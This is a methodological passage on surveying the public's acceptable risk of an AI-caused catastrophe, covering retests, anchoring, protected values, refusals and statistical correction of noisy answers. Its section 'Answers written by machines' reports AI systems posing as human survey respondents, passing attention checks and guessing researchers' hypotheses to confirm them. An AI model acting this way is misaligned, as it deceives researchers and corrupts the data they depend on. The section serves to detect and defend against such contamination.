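The comparison of "possible futures" and "1 in x" wording, described earlier, is a stricter test when separate groups see the two versions. A respondent who sees both in one interview may notice that the two are equivalent and repeat the earlier answer.

Surveyors can test the answer format in the same way. Desvousges and colleagues ran a second experiment, on preventing damage from oil spills. About half of the 1,607 respondents wrote down the most they would pay, and the others said yes or no to a single price. When the price was $1,000, 34% of those asked agreed to pay it, but only 3% of those who wrote their own figure gave $1,000 or more. People seem to find it much easier to agree to a stated price than to volunteer it. Risk questions may have the same problem, so a risk ladder and a box where respondents write their own figure may produce very different thresholds.

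If an answer fails the test, the surveyor can't tell which version is right, so they should publish both medians and treat the gap as uncertainty about the threshold. An answer can also pass because the two formats share a bias. If both ladders start at 1 in 10,000, for instance, their medians may agree only because the same first offer influenced both groups.

### Retest after some weeks

Respondents who have settled on a threshold should give roughly the same one a few weeks later. The gap between interviews should be long enough for them to forget their first answer but short enough that events are unlikely to change their minds. At the second interview, the surveyor should ask respondents whether they have read or heard anything about AI that changed their view.

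The classic evidence that survey answers can fail this test is Philip Converse's 1964 analysis of political interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. On one question, about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less. Converse concluded that a minority had a firm opinion and that the rest had none and answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer.

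Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that opinions were highly stable once he corrected for the error that vague questions introduce. A person with a steady view may answer a vague question differently each time because they interpret it differently. This error was about as large among educated and politically interested people as among others, which suggested that the questions caused it.

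A retest correlation can't settle this argument by itself. A correlation of 0.4 could mean that 40% of respondents have a firm threshold and the rest answer at random. It could also mean that everyone has a firm threshold but the noise in each answer has 1.5 times the variance of the thresholds. The pattern of changes between the two tests is more informative. If answers have a standard deviation of about two rungs, roughly half the sample should land in exactly the same interval twice under the first explanation, but fewer than one in five under the second. Real samples will probably contain some of each, and people who remember their first answer will look firmer than they are.

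The surveyor also has to allow for a person's two answers agreeing by chance. If answers were spread evenly over the ladder's nine intervals, two random answers would fall in the same or adjacent intervals 31% of the time. Real answers bunch together, so the rate of chance agreement will be higher. Pairing each person's first answer with another respondent's second answer gives a fair benchmark for that rate.

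People can also pass the retest by misreading the offers in the same way both times.

### A counter-offer with arguments

Respondents may never have considered what their answer commits them to, so the counter-offer shows them the implications and lets them change their answer. A respondent whose limit is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 could read: "You would go ahead if the chance of the accident were 1 in 10,000. Your own chance of dying in it would then be about 1 in 100,000. You would give up the cures if the chance of the accident were 1 in 1,000."

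The respondent then reads an argument in each direction, in random order, and each one ends with an offer:

- **For accepting 1 in 1,000.** "Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If the cures prevented half of those deaths, they would save 100 million lives in 20 years. A 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident costs 800,000 lives on average."
- **For refusing 1 in 10,000.** "The accident would kill people who never agreed to the risk. Losing one person in ten all at once could also destroy hospitals, food supplies and governments, and harm everyone who survived."

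Under the first argument, someone who rejects 1 in 1,000 is treating a death in the accident as more than 125 times as bad as a death from cancer, if deaths are all they count. They may well stand by that, since it could be right for the reasons given in the second argument. The test is whether they still choose the same limit after seeing the comparison.

Every respondent should hear both the argument for accepting more risk and the argument for accepting less, whatever their first answer. If only cautious people had to defend their answers, the exercise would push the sample as a whole towards accepting more risk. A respondent who revises once and repeats the revised answer at the retest has given the kind of considered answer the test is meant to find.

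Keeping the same answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because people like to appear consistent. Reconsidering an answer may also not remove whatever first influenced it. In one experiment by Ariely and colleagues, a computer checked every price people gave by offering them 5 cents more and 5 cents less. If their replies didn't fit the price, it prompted them to reconsider. The arbitrary number they had seen at the start still affected their prices.

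### Reasons in the respondent's own words

After the first ladder, respondents answer an open question, "Why did you stop there?" Two coders read each reply without seeing the number the respondent stopped at. A reply passes if it mentions both something gained, such as the cures, and something risked, such as the deaths. For example, "I'd love to see cancer gone, but not if there's a real chance of losing that many people" passes, but "It sounded low enough" doesn't. Replies that reject any trade of lives for cures need a separate code, because these respondents may have a considered view but no threshold.

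Respondents may fail only because they dislike writing, and people with more education will tend to write fuller replies. An interviewer who records spoken reasons can reduce this problem. People can also invent a reason after picking a number arbitrarily, so a good explanation shows that they understood the trade but not that it determined their answer.

### When a coherent answer has an arbitrary level

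Someone could do well on most of these tests even if their answer isn't a considered threshold, because people can know which of two things is worth more while having little idea what either is worth. Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for those with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

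In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise and said how much money they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but the gap between them didn't close over nine rounds. It also persisted when Ariely and colleagues scaled the noises and payments up tenfold, and when people bid against each other in an auction.

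Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable values. The decision is easy if the first price falls outside that range, but if it falls inside, people choose arbitrarily, remember the choice, and keep later answers consistent with it. In another experiment, people considered prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents, one for each of three noises, in either ascending or descending order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three prices, but the first price still mattered more than the latest one.

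A respondent in a tolerance survey could behave in the same way. Suppose any limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 would seem reasonable to them, and they happen to accept a first offer of 1 in 10,000. They then reject much larger risks, accept smaller ones, raise their limit when fewer people would die, and perhaps repeat the answer from memory a month later. Their answers would pass the ordering test, the within-person scope test and the retest, and so would look like a settled threshold.

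The randomised starting points described earlier, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, can expose the problem, because both groups should end at the same thresholds if they mean them. With starting offers $S_1$ and $S_2$ and median thresholds $T_1$ and $T_2$, the pull of the start is

$$\text{pull} = \frac{\log(T_1/T_2)}{\log(S_1/S_2)}$$

A pull of 0 means the starting offer made no difference, and a pull of 1 means thresholds moved as far as the starting offers did. Applying the formula to average answers from Ariely and colleagues gives 0.25 for the noise experiment above and 0.35 for the first price in the experiment with three noises. It gives 0.62 for an experiment without money, in which people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and enduring the noise for various lengths of time.

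If tolerance surveys had a pull of 0.25, starting offers three rungs apart would produce medians that differed about sixfold. With a pull of 0.62, they would differ roughly seventyfold. How people judge prices in cents is a poor guide to how they judge catastrophes, so only an experiment with the ladder itself can measure the pull.

This objection weakens the case for a precise threshold more than the case for a range. If large majorities reject 1 in 100 and accept 1 in 10 million whichever end of the ladder they start from, the starting point doesn't explain those answers, and a regulator can rely on them, leaving only the rungs in between uncertain. Comparisons may also be more reliable than absolute values. In the noise experiments, the first price changed how much people charged to listen to the noise but had no detectable effect on how they ranked it against annoyances such as missing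 a bus.

The surveyor can check which individuals the starting offer influenced by running the retest from the other starting point. Comparing two groups can't show this. Respondents whose answers move towards the new starting point probably had no exact limit in mind. Those whose answers stay the same may have one, or may remember what they said before.

### Answers written by machines

Researchers who use consistency checks assume that a person is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and kept its answers consistent with its earlier ones. It could probably pass nearly all of the tests above. Westwood also found that the system could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it, so it might even pass a test of whether separate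 groups respond to scope.

Researchers disagree about how often AI answers online surveys in place of people. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms supplied them. Among people tested in person, 2.4% failed. A second study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found far fewer among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), that study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

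Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, paid for the second study and built the detection tool it used. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't shared the tool. The low figure therefore needs independent confirmation, but the high figures may not apply to a carefully managed panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that completing one survey is much easier for an AI system than maintaining a credible identity on a panel for months. They also distinguish fully automated respondents from people who get help with their answers.

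Chatbot help is the more immediate threat to the reasons test. In a Prolific pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but a chatbot can easily write a fluent paragraph about balancing cures against deaths. Keystroke records can help to identify pasted text, and *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that uses them. Response times are less reliable. Researchers who had used them to suggest that there were bots in their own data later accepted, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that this evidence was insufficient.

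Careless or dishonest people remain a problem too. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that many apparent bots were people in other countries who took surveys for money and spoke little English. Such respondents should fail the ordering and reasons tests fairly often. AI systems are harder to catch because they can be more consistent than people. In the Prolific researchers' survey, three chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure of quality.

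Keeping only respondents who pass every test could therefore make the sample worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are machines that always pass, and 40% of the 900 people pass. The surveyor keeps 360 people and 100 machines, so the share of machines rises from 10% to 22%. It is safer to recruit people at known addresses, check identities separately from the answers, and interview a smaller sample in person with the same questions. If the online sample is much more coherent than the in-person sample, the surveyor should suspect the online data.

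### One respondent, scored

An interviewer meets Ruth, an invented respondent, in person. Her ladder starts at 1 in 1,000, and at the retest four weeks later it starts at 1 in a million.

| Test | Ruth's answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First ladder | No to 1 in 1,000; yes to 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Limit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Reasons | "My sister had cancer, so I want those cures. But one in a thousand is a real chance of losing millions of people." | Pass |
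| Ordering | No to 1 in 100; yes to 1 in 10 million | Pass |
| Scope: 8 million deaths | Limit between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | Right direction, but less than the predicted two rungs |
| Scope: one rare cancer cured | Limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Pass |
| Format: "1 in x" wording | Limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Pass, but one interval lower |
| Counter-offer | Still no to 1 in 1,000 and yes to 1 in 10,000 after both arguments | Pass |
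| Retest | Limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Pass, but one interval closer to the new start |

Adding up the passes would hide the most useful detail, which is that Ruth's answers for the original accident and cures varied only at 1 in 10,000. She never accepted 1 in 1,000 and never refused 1 in 100,000. She accepted 1 in 10,000 on the first ladder and after the arguments, but refused it in the "1 in x" wording and at the retest. The wording may have made the risk feel larger, and the lower starting point may have pulled her answer down at the retest, or she may be undecided about that rung. The surveyor can't tell from her answers which explanation is right, and should therefore record her considered threshold as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

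## Interpreting zeros, refusals and very high answers

Ruth's limit fell in the middle of the ladder, but some respondents will reject every offer, down to 1 in 100 million, and a few will accept them all. Those who reject every offer fall in the lowest interval, which includes both people who would accept a risk of 1 in a billion and people who would never accept any risk.

A person who rejects every risk offered may still accept a smaller one, or may refuse to trade lives for benefits at any odds. They may also distrust whoever would build the system, doubt that the cures will arrive, or be pressing "no" to finish sooner. When respondents type their own number, a zero can also be a small number rounded down. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a 1% risk, and any of these reasons could explain their answers.

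### Values people refuse to trade

Psychologists use the term "protected value" for a value that someone won't give up for any benefit. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca argued in *Protected Values* (1997) that such values express rules about actions that hold whatever the consequences. On this account, a respondent who rejects every offer may object to the act of exposing people to the accident, in which case lowering its probability wouldn't change the answer.

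Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) argued in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that people feel tainted by merely considering a trade that their "sacred values" forbid, so a surveyor who keeps pressing for an answer may offend them. People object more to trading lives for money (a taboo trade) than to trading lives for other lives (a tragic one). Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade when someone redescribes it as tragic or routine. A question about accepting risk in return for cancer cures should therefore produce fewer refusals than one about accepting it for economic growth.

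Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether these values are as absolute as people claim. They asked 49 people to imagine being a regulator who must decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species. For each harm, participants rated the wheat at different odds, then said whether any chance of that harm was acceptable. When the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat this often:

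| Chance of harm | Cases without a protected value | Cases with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People approved the wheat in 43% of the lowest-risk cases, even though they later called it unacceptable unless it did no harm. This may overstate how flexible they were. The software made people redo their answers if they rated a worse option higher, so careless answers could also produce a trend in the right direction. Baron and Leshner also suggest that people may treat 1 in 10 million as no risk at all, in which case approving the wheat didn't feel like a trade-off. Still, people claimed a protected value in 11% of the stomach-ache cases, so some absolute statements probably involve little thought.

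### How many refusals soften

Economists have the same problem when they ask what people would pay for cleaner water or to protect rare birds. Some respondents give a protest answer, which rejects the question or the trade it proposes. *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) analysed 157 such studies. Protest answers made up 18% of responses on average and as much as 59%, according to *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019).

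The usual advice, repeated in a guide for surveyors by MARBEFES (2026), is to allow zeros and then separate real ones from protests. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 people would not contribute to a conservation fund. Most of them said they couldn't afford it or already gave to another cause, and the researchers counted these as real zeros. A tolerance survey can't use the same rule. Paying nothing for the birds implies that they are worth nothing to the respondent, but a zero in a tolerance survey has almost the opposite meaning, because refusing any risk implies that the accident is infinitely bad.

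Researchers have tried several ways to soften refusals. Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *‘When to Take “No” for an Answer’?*, interviewed 746 people in southern England about paying higher water bills for a more reliable supply. Interviewers gave the 187 who protested a half-page text inviting them to set aside their feelings about water companies and the government, and 56 changed their answer. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, participants tried to think of benefits that would justify a forbidden act. Szabó (2011), in *Reducing protest responses by deliberative monetary valuation*, used group discussion. The Bet On It blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a study in which Tetlock changed a proposal for markets in organs and adoptions to meet people's objections, for example by adding vouchers for the poor.

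| Follow-up | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of justifying benefits (Baron and Leshner) | 48% of values protected | 34% | 29% |
| Text about distrust (Atkinson and colleagues) | 25% protested | 17.5% | 30% |
| Group discussion (Szabó) | 29% protested | 13% | 55% |
| Meeting objections (Bet On It) | 90% opposed | 60% opposed | 33% |

Some attempts did worse, such as Baron and Leshner's first experiment, in which only 10% of protected values changed. Some respondents may also have softened their answers out of politeness. When Atkinson and colleagues tried a similar text in a survey about tropical wildlife, it reduced real zeros as well as protests, so it may only have made people more willing to say yes. Surveyors should expect most refusals to remain after a short follow-up.

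### A follow-up for people who reject every offer

Respondents who have refused 1 in 100 million go through up to four steps:

1. "Now suppose the accident happens in only 1 out of 1 billion possible futures. That is ten times less likely than the last offer. Should the system go ahead?"
2. "Some danger exists without this system. The chance that an asteroid kills everyone in the next 20 years is about 1 in 5 million, or 200 times the chance you have just refused. Would you still say no?"
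3. "Without the system, cancer treatment improves at today's pace. The cures could save about 100 million lives over those 20 years. Would you still say no?"
4. "What is your main reason?"

The asteroid figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* quotes his estimate of one in a million. Ord's book *The Precipice* gives that estimate for the next hundred years, so the figure for 20 years is about a fifth as large. Ord's estimate covers only strikes that end humanity, and a strike that kills a tenth of people is more likely. Refusing the AI system doesn't remove the asteroid risk, so a respondent can accept everything in step 2 and still say no without contradiction.

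Most respondents explain their answer straight after the ladder, but here the surveyor should ask for the explanation at the end. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people accepted 36% of the risks to their protected values when they judged specific risks first, but 18% when they stated their principles first. People seem to try to keep to a rule once they have stated it. Steps 2 and 3 may suggest reasons to respondents, though, so the surveyor could ask a random few before step 1 and compare their explanations with the others.

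| Reply | Likely meaning | What to do and how to code it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes at step 1 | A very small tolerance | Limit between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million |
| Yes at step 2 or 3 | Hadn't considered the existing danger or the cost of refusing | Repeat the ladder; record both answers |
| "Nobody has the right to risk other people's lives" | Absolute refusal | Rejects every offer; separate category |
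| "I don't trust the company" or "the real risk is higher" | Distrust | Repeat the ladder with a trusted source for the estimate |
| "Those cures will never happen" | Disbelief in the benefit | Repeat the ladder with cures that already work |
| "No idea" or "I just clicked" | Confusion or inattention | Explain and repeat the ladder; if nothing changes, code as missing |

Baron and Leshner's wording is a good model for handling distrust. They told participants to suppose that the probabilities came from the most objective source they could imagine, such as scientists with no financial interest. If a respondent then accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000, the surveyor should report that as the respondent's tolerance when the estimate is trustworthy. If the respondent still refuses, the surveyor should keep their first answer. The distrust is also a finding, since a regulator will have to deal with real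 companies.

One more offer helps to catch inattention: "The cures arrive and the accident cannot happen. Should the system go ahead?" Someone who says no isn't reacting to the risk. They may dislike AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, or may not be reading the questions. Asking how hard the decision was also helps. Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make a choice easier because people rule out the trade at once. A refusal that felt easy but upsetting is therefore better explained by a protected value than by confusion.

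Surveyors should also look for protest reasons behind answers in the middle of the scale. Frey and Pirscher asked 1,335 Germans what they would pay for better treatment of farm animals, and asked nearly all of them why. About 32% gave a protest reason, but only 9% gave one and also said they would pay nothing.

### Is an absolute refusal a considered threshold?

If a respondent goes through all four steps and still says that nobody may gamble with other people's lives, their view can be coherent. They need only believe that there are things people may not do to each other, not that a death is infinitely bad, and they remain free to risk their own life. Their answer may also be unusually stable when the question is reworded, as a considered threshold has to be. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that describing the outcomes of environmental choices positively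 or negatively changed the answers of people with few protected values, but not of people with strong ones.

One objection to refusing the system is that no option carries zero risk. Without the system, the asteroid risk remains and people will still die of cancer. The refuser can reply that nobody sends an asteroid, and that a rule against imposing risks doesn't require anyone to minimise total risk. The surveyor can test this by asking whether they would accept the system if it also deflected any such asteroid, so that building it replaced a 1 in 5 million chance of disaster with a 1 in a billion chance. Anyone who still refuses is following a rule against imposing risks, while anyone who now accepts cares about total risk, and the surveyor can look for their threshold.

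The other objection is that the same person accepts comparable risks elsewhere. Baron and Leshner give the example of crossing a street to collect $1,000. Driving is a better example because it endangers other people, whereas crossing a street mainly risks one's own life. More than 7,000 pedestrians die on US roads each year and the US has about 240 million drivers, so an average driver has roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance each year of being involved in such a death. The refuser may answer that pedestrians benefit from roads too. But if benefits to the people exposed can justify a risk, cancer cures might justify one as well, and the disagreement is again about how large a risk is acceptable. A better answer is that no driver can kill a tenth of humanity, and that some losses are too large for anyone to risk. The refuser could also admit that their driving breaks their own rule. As Baron and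 Leshner point out, people who learn that they have violated a value may regret the act and keep the value.

Neither objection shows that respondents who refuse are confused. If they still refuse after the follow-up and at the retest, their refusal is a considered answer. Calling it a threshold of 0% would be misleading, because a threshold describes a trade that they have rejected. It is more accurate to report that they refused at every probability offered.

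### Answers of 50% or more

Accepting a 1 in 10 risk isn't necessarily careless. If the cures save 100 million lives, the accident kills 800 million, and nothing else matters, the formula from the first section gives

$$p^* = \frac{100}{100+800} = \frac{1}{9}$$

Accepting a 1 in 2 risk is much harder to explain, because it means weighing the gain and the loss equally. The respondent may have misread the scale or given a likelihood estimate, or may not care about the outcome. In an open answer box, they may also have meant "fifty-fifty". A few people really are willing to gamble, perhaps because they have incurable cancer or feel an absolute duty to save patients. Protected values can therefore produce very high answers as well as zeros.

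Anyone who accepts 1 in 10 should get two more offers, one with the accident in 50 million of the 100 million futures and one with it in all of them. The surveyor then restates the highest risk they accepted ("You would go ahead even if 800 million people died in half of the possible futures. Is that right?") and asks how likely they think such an accident really is and what their reason is.

| What the respondent does | Likely meaning | What to do and how to code it |
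|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the answer when the surveyor restates it | Misread scale | Repeat the ladder; record both answers |
| Gives the same figure for likelihood, and says that it is why AI should stop | Likelihood estimate | Move the figure to the likelihood question; repeat the ladder |
| Accepts a certain accident and says the outcome doesn't matter | Indifference | Accepts every offer; separate category |
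| Accepts a certain accident but gives no reason, and fails the ordering test | Inattention | Missing |
| Accepts 1 in 2, refuses certainty and names a benefit | Willingness to gamble | Keep the answer |

If a respondent gives the same figure for the risk they expect and the risk they would accept, the match alone doesn't prove that the second answer was a likelihood estimate, because a person can believe that a risk is 50% and also accept it. The scope test can support a respondent's claim that they are gambling, since someone who really is gambling should accept less risk when the system cures only one rare cancer.

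People can also type very high answers in an open box to express enthusiasm. Twenty people in Frey and Pirscher's survey typed prices such as 9999999. When someone's comments explained that they meant the price to show strong support, Frey and Pirscher lowered it to the highest plausible price in the data. A respondent who types 100% to show support for AI should get the follow-up instead, because any cap would be a guess.

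### Why deleting refusals raises the result

Analysts of willingness-to-pay surveys usually delete protest answers. Suppose 1,000 people complete the ladder and a quarter of them refuse every offer, about the same share as protested over water bills:

| Highest chance accepted | Everyone | Refusals deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 300 |
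| None | 250 | 0 |
| **Median** | **1 in 100,000** | **1 in 10,000** |
| **Share accepting 1 in 10,000** | **45%** | **60%** |

Deleting the refusals makes the median ten times higher and turns a minority in favour of a 1 in 10,000 risk into a majority. Deleting them would be harmless only if refusers would otherwise have answered like everyone else. The wheat experiment suggests they wouldn't, because at every probability people approved the wheat at most about half as often when they held a protected value as when they didn't.

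Deleting protest answers from a willingness-to-pay survey can bias the result in either direction. Frey and Pirscher cite one study in which including protest answers raised the average price by 46%, and another that linked protest to lower prices. Someone who protests against a water company may still value the water highly. Similarly, some distrustful respondents in a tolerance survey may accept fairly large risks once they trust the estimate, so the surveyor should repeat the ladder with them before coding a refusal.

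The surveyor should delete only answers that remain confused or inattentive after the follow-up, apply the same rule to very low and very high answers, and publish how many answers it removed. Absolute refusals count as "no" to every offer. Replacing them with a tiny probability is risky if the analyst then averages thresholds on a logarithmic scale. If a quarter of the sample refuses, coding each refusal as 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a billion makes the average threshold 5.6 times lower, even though no respondent gave either number.

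## Estimating the public's threshold from noisy answers

Once the surveyor has coded every answer, a regulator still needs a single figure for the public. A minority of uninformative answers can badly distort the mean, as with the answers of 50% described earlier. Suppose 70% of respondents want zero risk and the other 30% type a random number between 0% and 100%. The random answers average 50%, so the mean is 0.3 × 50% = 15%, while the median is 0%.

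The median also fails if enough answers are random. If 60% of respondents typed random numbers, the median would be about 17%. Even a small minority answering at random can distort the measured share who accept a particular offer, because they say yes half the time to yes-or-no questions. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) describes this problem in a technique for asking about sensitive behaviour, and finds the largest distortion when the true share is close to zero. If 1% of attentive respondents would accept a 1 in 10 risk and a tenth of the sample answers at random, the survey will show 5.9% accepting it.

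### An error model in powers of ten

The ladder covers seven powers of ten, so it is easier to work with the exponent, which is −4 for 1 in 10,000 and −2 for 1 in 100. A mistake that makes an answer ten times too high then adds 1 to it, wherever it started. For person $i$, who answers in format $f$ on occasion $t$, the model is

$$y_{ift} = \theta_i + b_f + e_{ift}$$

Here $y$ is the observed answer and $\theta$ is the person's threshold. The format effect $b$ is how much a format raises or lowers answers on average, and the error $e$ covers everything else, such as a slip or a passing mood. Zero has no logarithm, so the model leaves out people who refuse every offer, and the analyst has to count them separately.

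When researchers randomly assign respondents to question formats, the groups have the same thresholds on average, apart from chance. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the format caused the difference. But the comparison doesn't show which format is biased.

Researchers can estimate the size of the error by asking people the same question twice in the same format. Each person's threshold and the format effect cancel out of the difference between their two answers, so the error variance is half the variance of that difference.

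Survey statisticians have long used models like this one. Biemer, in *Simple Response Variance*, traces them to a 1964 paper by Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker. Their "index of inconsistency" is the share of the variance in answers that comes from error, which equals 1 minus the retest reliability. For ordinary attitude questions, *Measurement Error When Surveying Issue Positions* cites an average quality of 0.64 (1 is perfect measurement) in a large European survey and reliabilities as low as 0.5 in the United States. A single question about an unfamiliar catastrophe could easily score lower.

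### Correcting for unreliable answers

Suppose the answers have a median of 1 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of 2 powers of ten, and the retest reliability is 0.36. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, so the variance of the thresholds is

$$0.36 \times 2^2 = 1.44$$

and their standard deviation is 1.2. A risk of 1% is two powers of ten above the median. That is one standard deviation of the raw answers, and a normal curve puts 16% of people beyond it. But it is 1.67 standard deviations of the thresholds, which leaves only about 5%.

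| Chance of the accident | Share accepting, raw answers | Share accepting, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69% | 80% |
| 1 in 1 million | 84% | 95% |

The correction doesn't change the median, but it lowers the estimated share of people at both extremes. The raw answers overstate how many people would accept a 1% risk and how many would refuse a one-in-a-million risk.

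Nutrition researchers use the same correction because a survey may record only one or two days of a person's meals. *Modelling of Usual Nutrient Intakes* explains that even two-day averages put too many people at both extremes. The remedy described in *Risk Assessment to Underpin Food Regulatory Decisions* moves each person's value towards the group mean:

$$\text{corrected value} = \text{mean} + \frac{\text{SD between people}}{\text{observed SD}} \times (\text{value} - \text{mean})$$

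For zinc intake among older Australian women, the ratio was 0.4. In the tolerance example it is 1.2/2 = 0.6, so an answer of 1 in 100 becomes about 1 in 630. The corrected values have the right spread, but the best guess about each person uses the reliability, 0.36, in place of 0.6, which gives about 1 in 1,900. An analyst who used best guesses to count people with extreme views would find too few.

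The result depends heavily on the reliability estimate. If the surveyor retests 200 people and finds a reliability of 0.36, the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.48, and the corrected share accepting a 1% risk anywhere from 2% to 7%. *A New Statistical Method for Estimating Usual Intakes of Nearly-Daily Consumed Foods* shows a similar sensitivity in diet data. The estimated share of US men who got too little folate fell from 16% to 2% as the assumed ratio of error variance to true variance rose from a quarter of the correct value to twice that value.

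### When the correction goes wrong

The calculation assumes that thresholds and errors are normally distributed on the log scale, that errors are independent of each other and of the thresholds, and that nobody's threshold changes between interviews.

When respondents remember their first answer, their errors on the two occasions become more similar, which inflates the estimated reliability. If this raises the estimate from 0.36 to 0.60, the analyst will report that 10% accept a 1% risk instead of 5%. Real changes of mind lower the retest correlation. If they lower it to 0.36 when the reliability is really 0.50, the analyst will report 5% instead of 8%. If the news moves everyone's threshold by the same amount, the correlation stays the same but the median shifts, so the analyst should report the median for each occasion.

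A third interview can separate changes of mind from error. David Heise showed in 1969 that, under certain assumptions, the reliability is

$$\frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. The formula works because changes of mind accumulate between the first interview and the third, while error doesn't. If neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.36 and the first and third at 0.26, the reliability is about 0.50. If all three correlations are 0.36, so is the reliability, and there is no sign of real change.

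A person's lasting reaction to a format can also be mistaken for a threshold, because someone who always finds "1 in x" frightening will give the same low answer twice. To detect this, the surveyor can switch the format for half of respondents in the retest. If answers correlate at 0.36 in the same format but only 0.25 across formats, 11% of the variance comes from lasting reactions to the wording. In that case, the thresholds have a standard deviation of 1.0, and only about 2% of people accept a 1% risk.

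The normal curve is the hardest assumption to check. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) used a similar correction, after a log transformation, to estimate how many of 889 datasets had low reliability. Noise made up only about 1% of the variance in that case, so readers can compare the fitted tails with the raw ones. In the tolerance example noise makes up 64%, which could hide a small group of people who really do favor high risk. *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws* (2018) offers corrections that don't require a normal curve, but they suit data with little noise. Averaging four independent answers from each person would help by raising the reliability from 0.36 to 0.69.

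### Treating answers as intervals

The ladder shows only which interval a person's answer falls in. Assigning everyone the midpoint would pretend to more precision than that. The analyst can instead calculate how many people a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ would put between the edges $a$ and $b$:

$$P(a < y \le b) = \Phi\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

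where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. The analyst then chooses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed counts most likely. Even without assuming a curve, the analyst knows that the raw share accepting 1 in 300 must lie between the shares for 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which are 16% and 31% in the example.

Typed answers also represent intervals, because people round. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) points out that an answer of 5% from someone who rounds to the nearest 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. But people round by different amounts, so Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed inferring each person's rounding habit from their answers to other questions.

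Giustinelli and colleagues refined this method by treating the middle and the ends of the scale separately. In one of their examples, a respondent answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The answers near the ends, 5 and 85, are multiples of 5, so the method treats the 5 as 2.5 to 7.5. The answers in the middle, 30 and 60, are multiples of 10, so it treats the 30 as 25 to 35. The method requires at least two answers to justify a narrower interval, because an interval that is too narrow may exclude what the person meant, which is worse than a vaguer result.

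Their respondents had each given about 107 answers over the years. A tolerance survey won't collect that many, but it could include half a dozen percentage questions on other topics. Rounding habits are fairly stable, with about 80% of people staying in the same or a neighbouring category between consecutive interviews two years apart.

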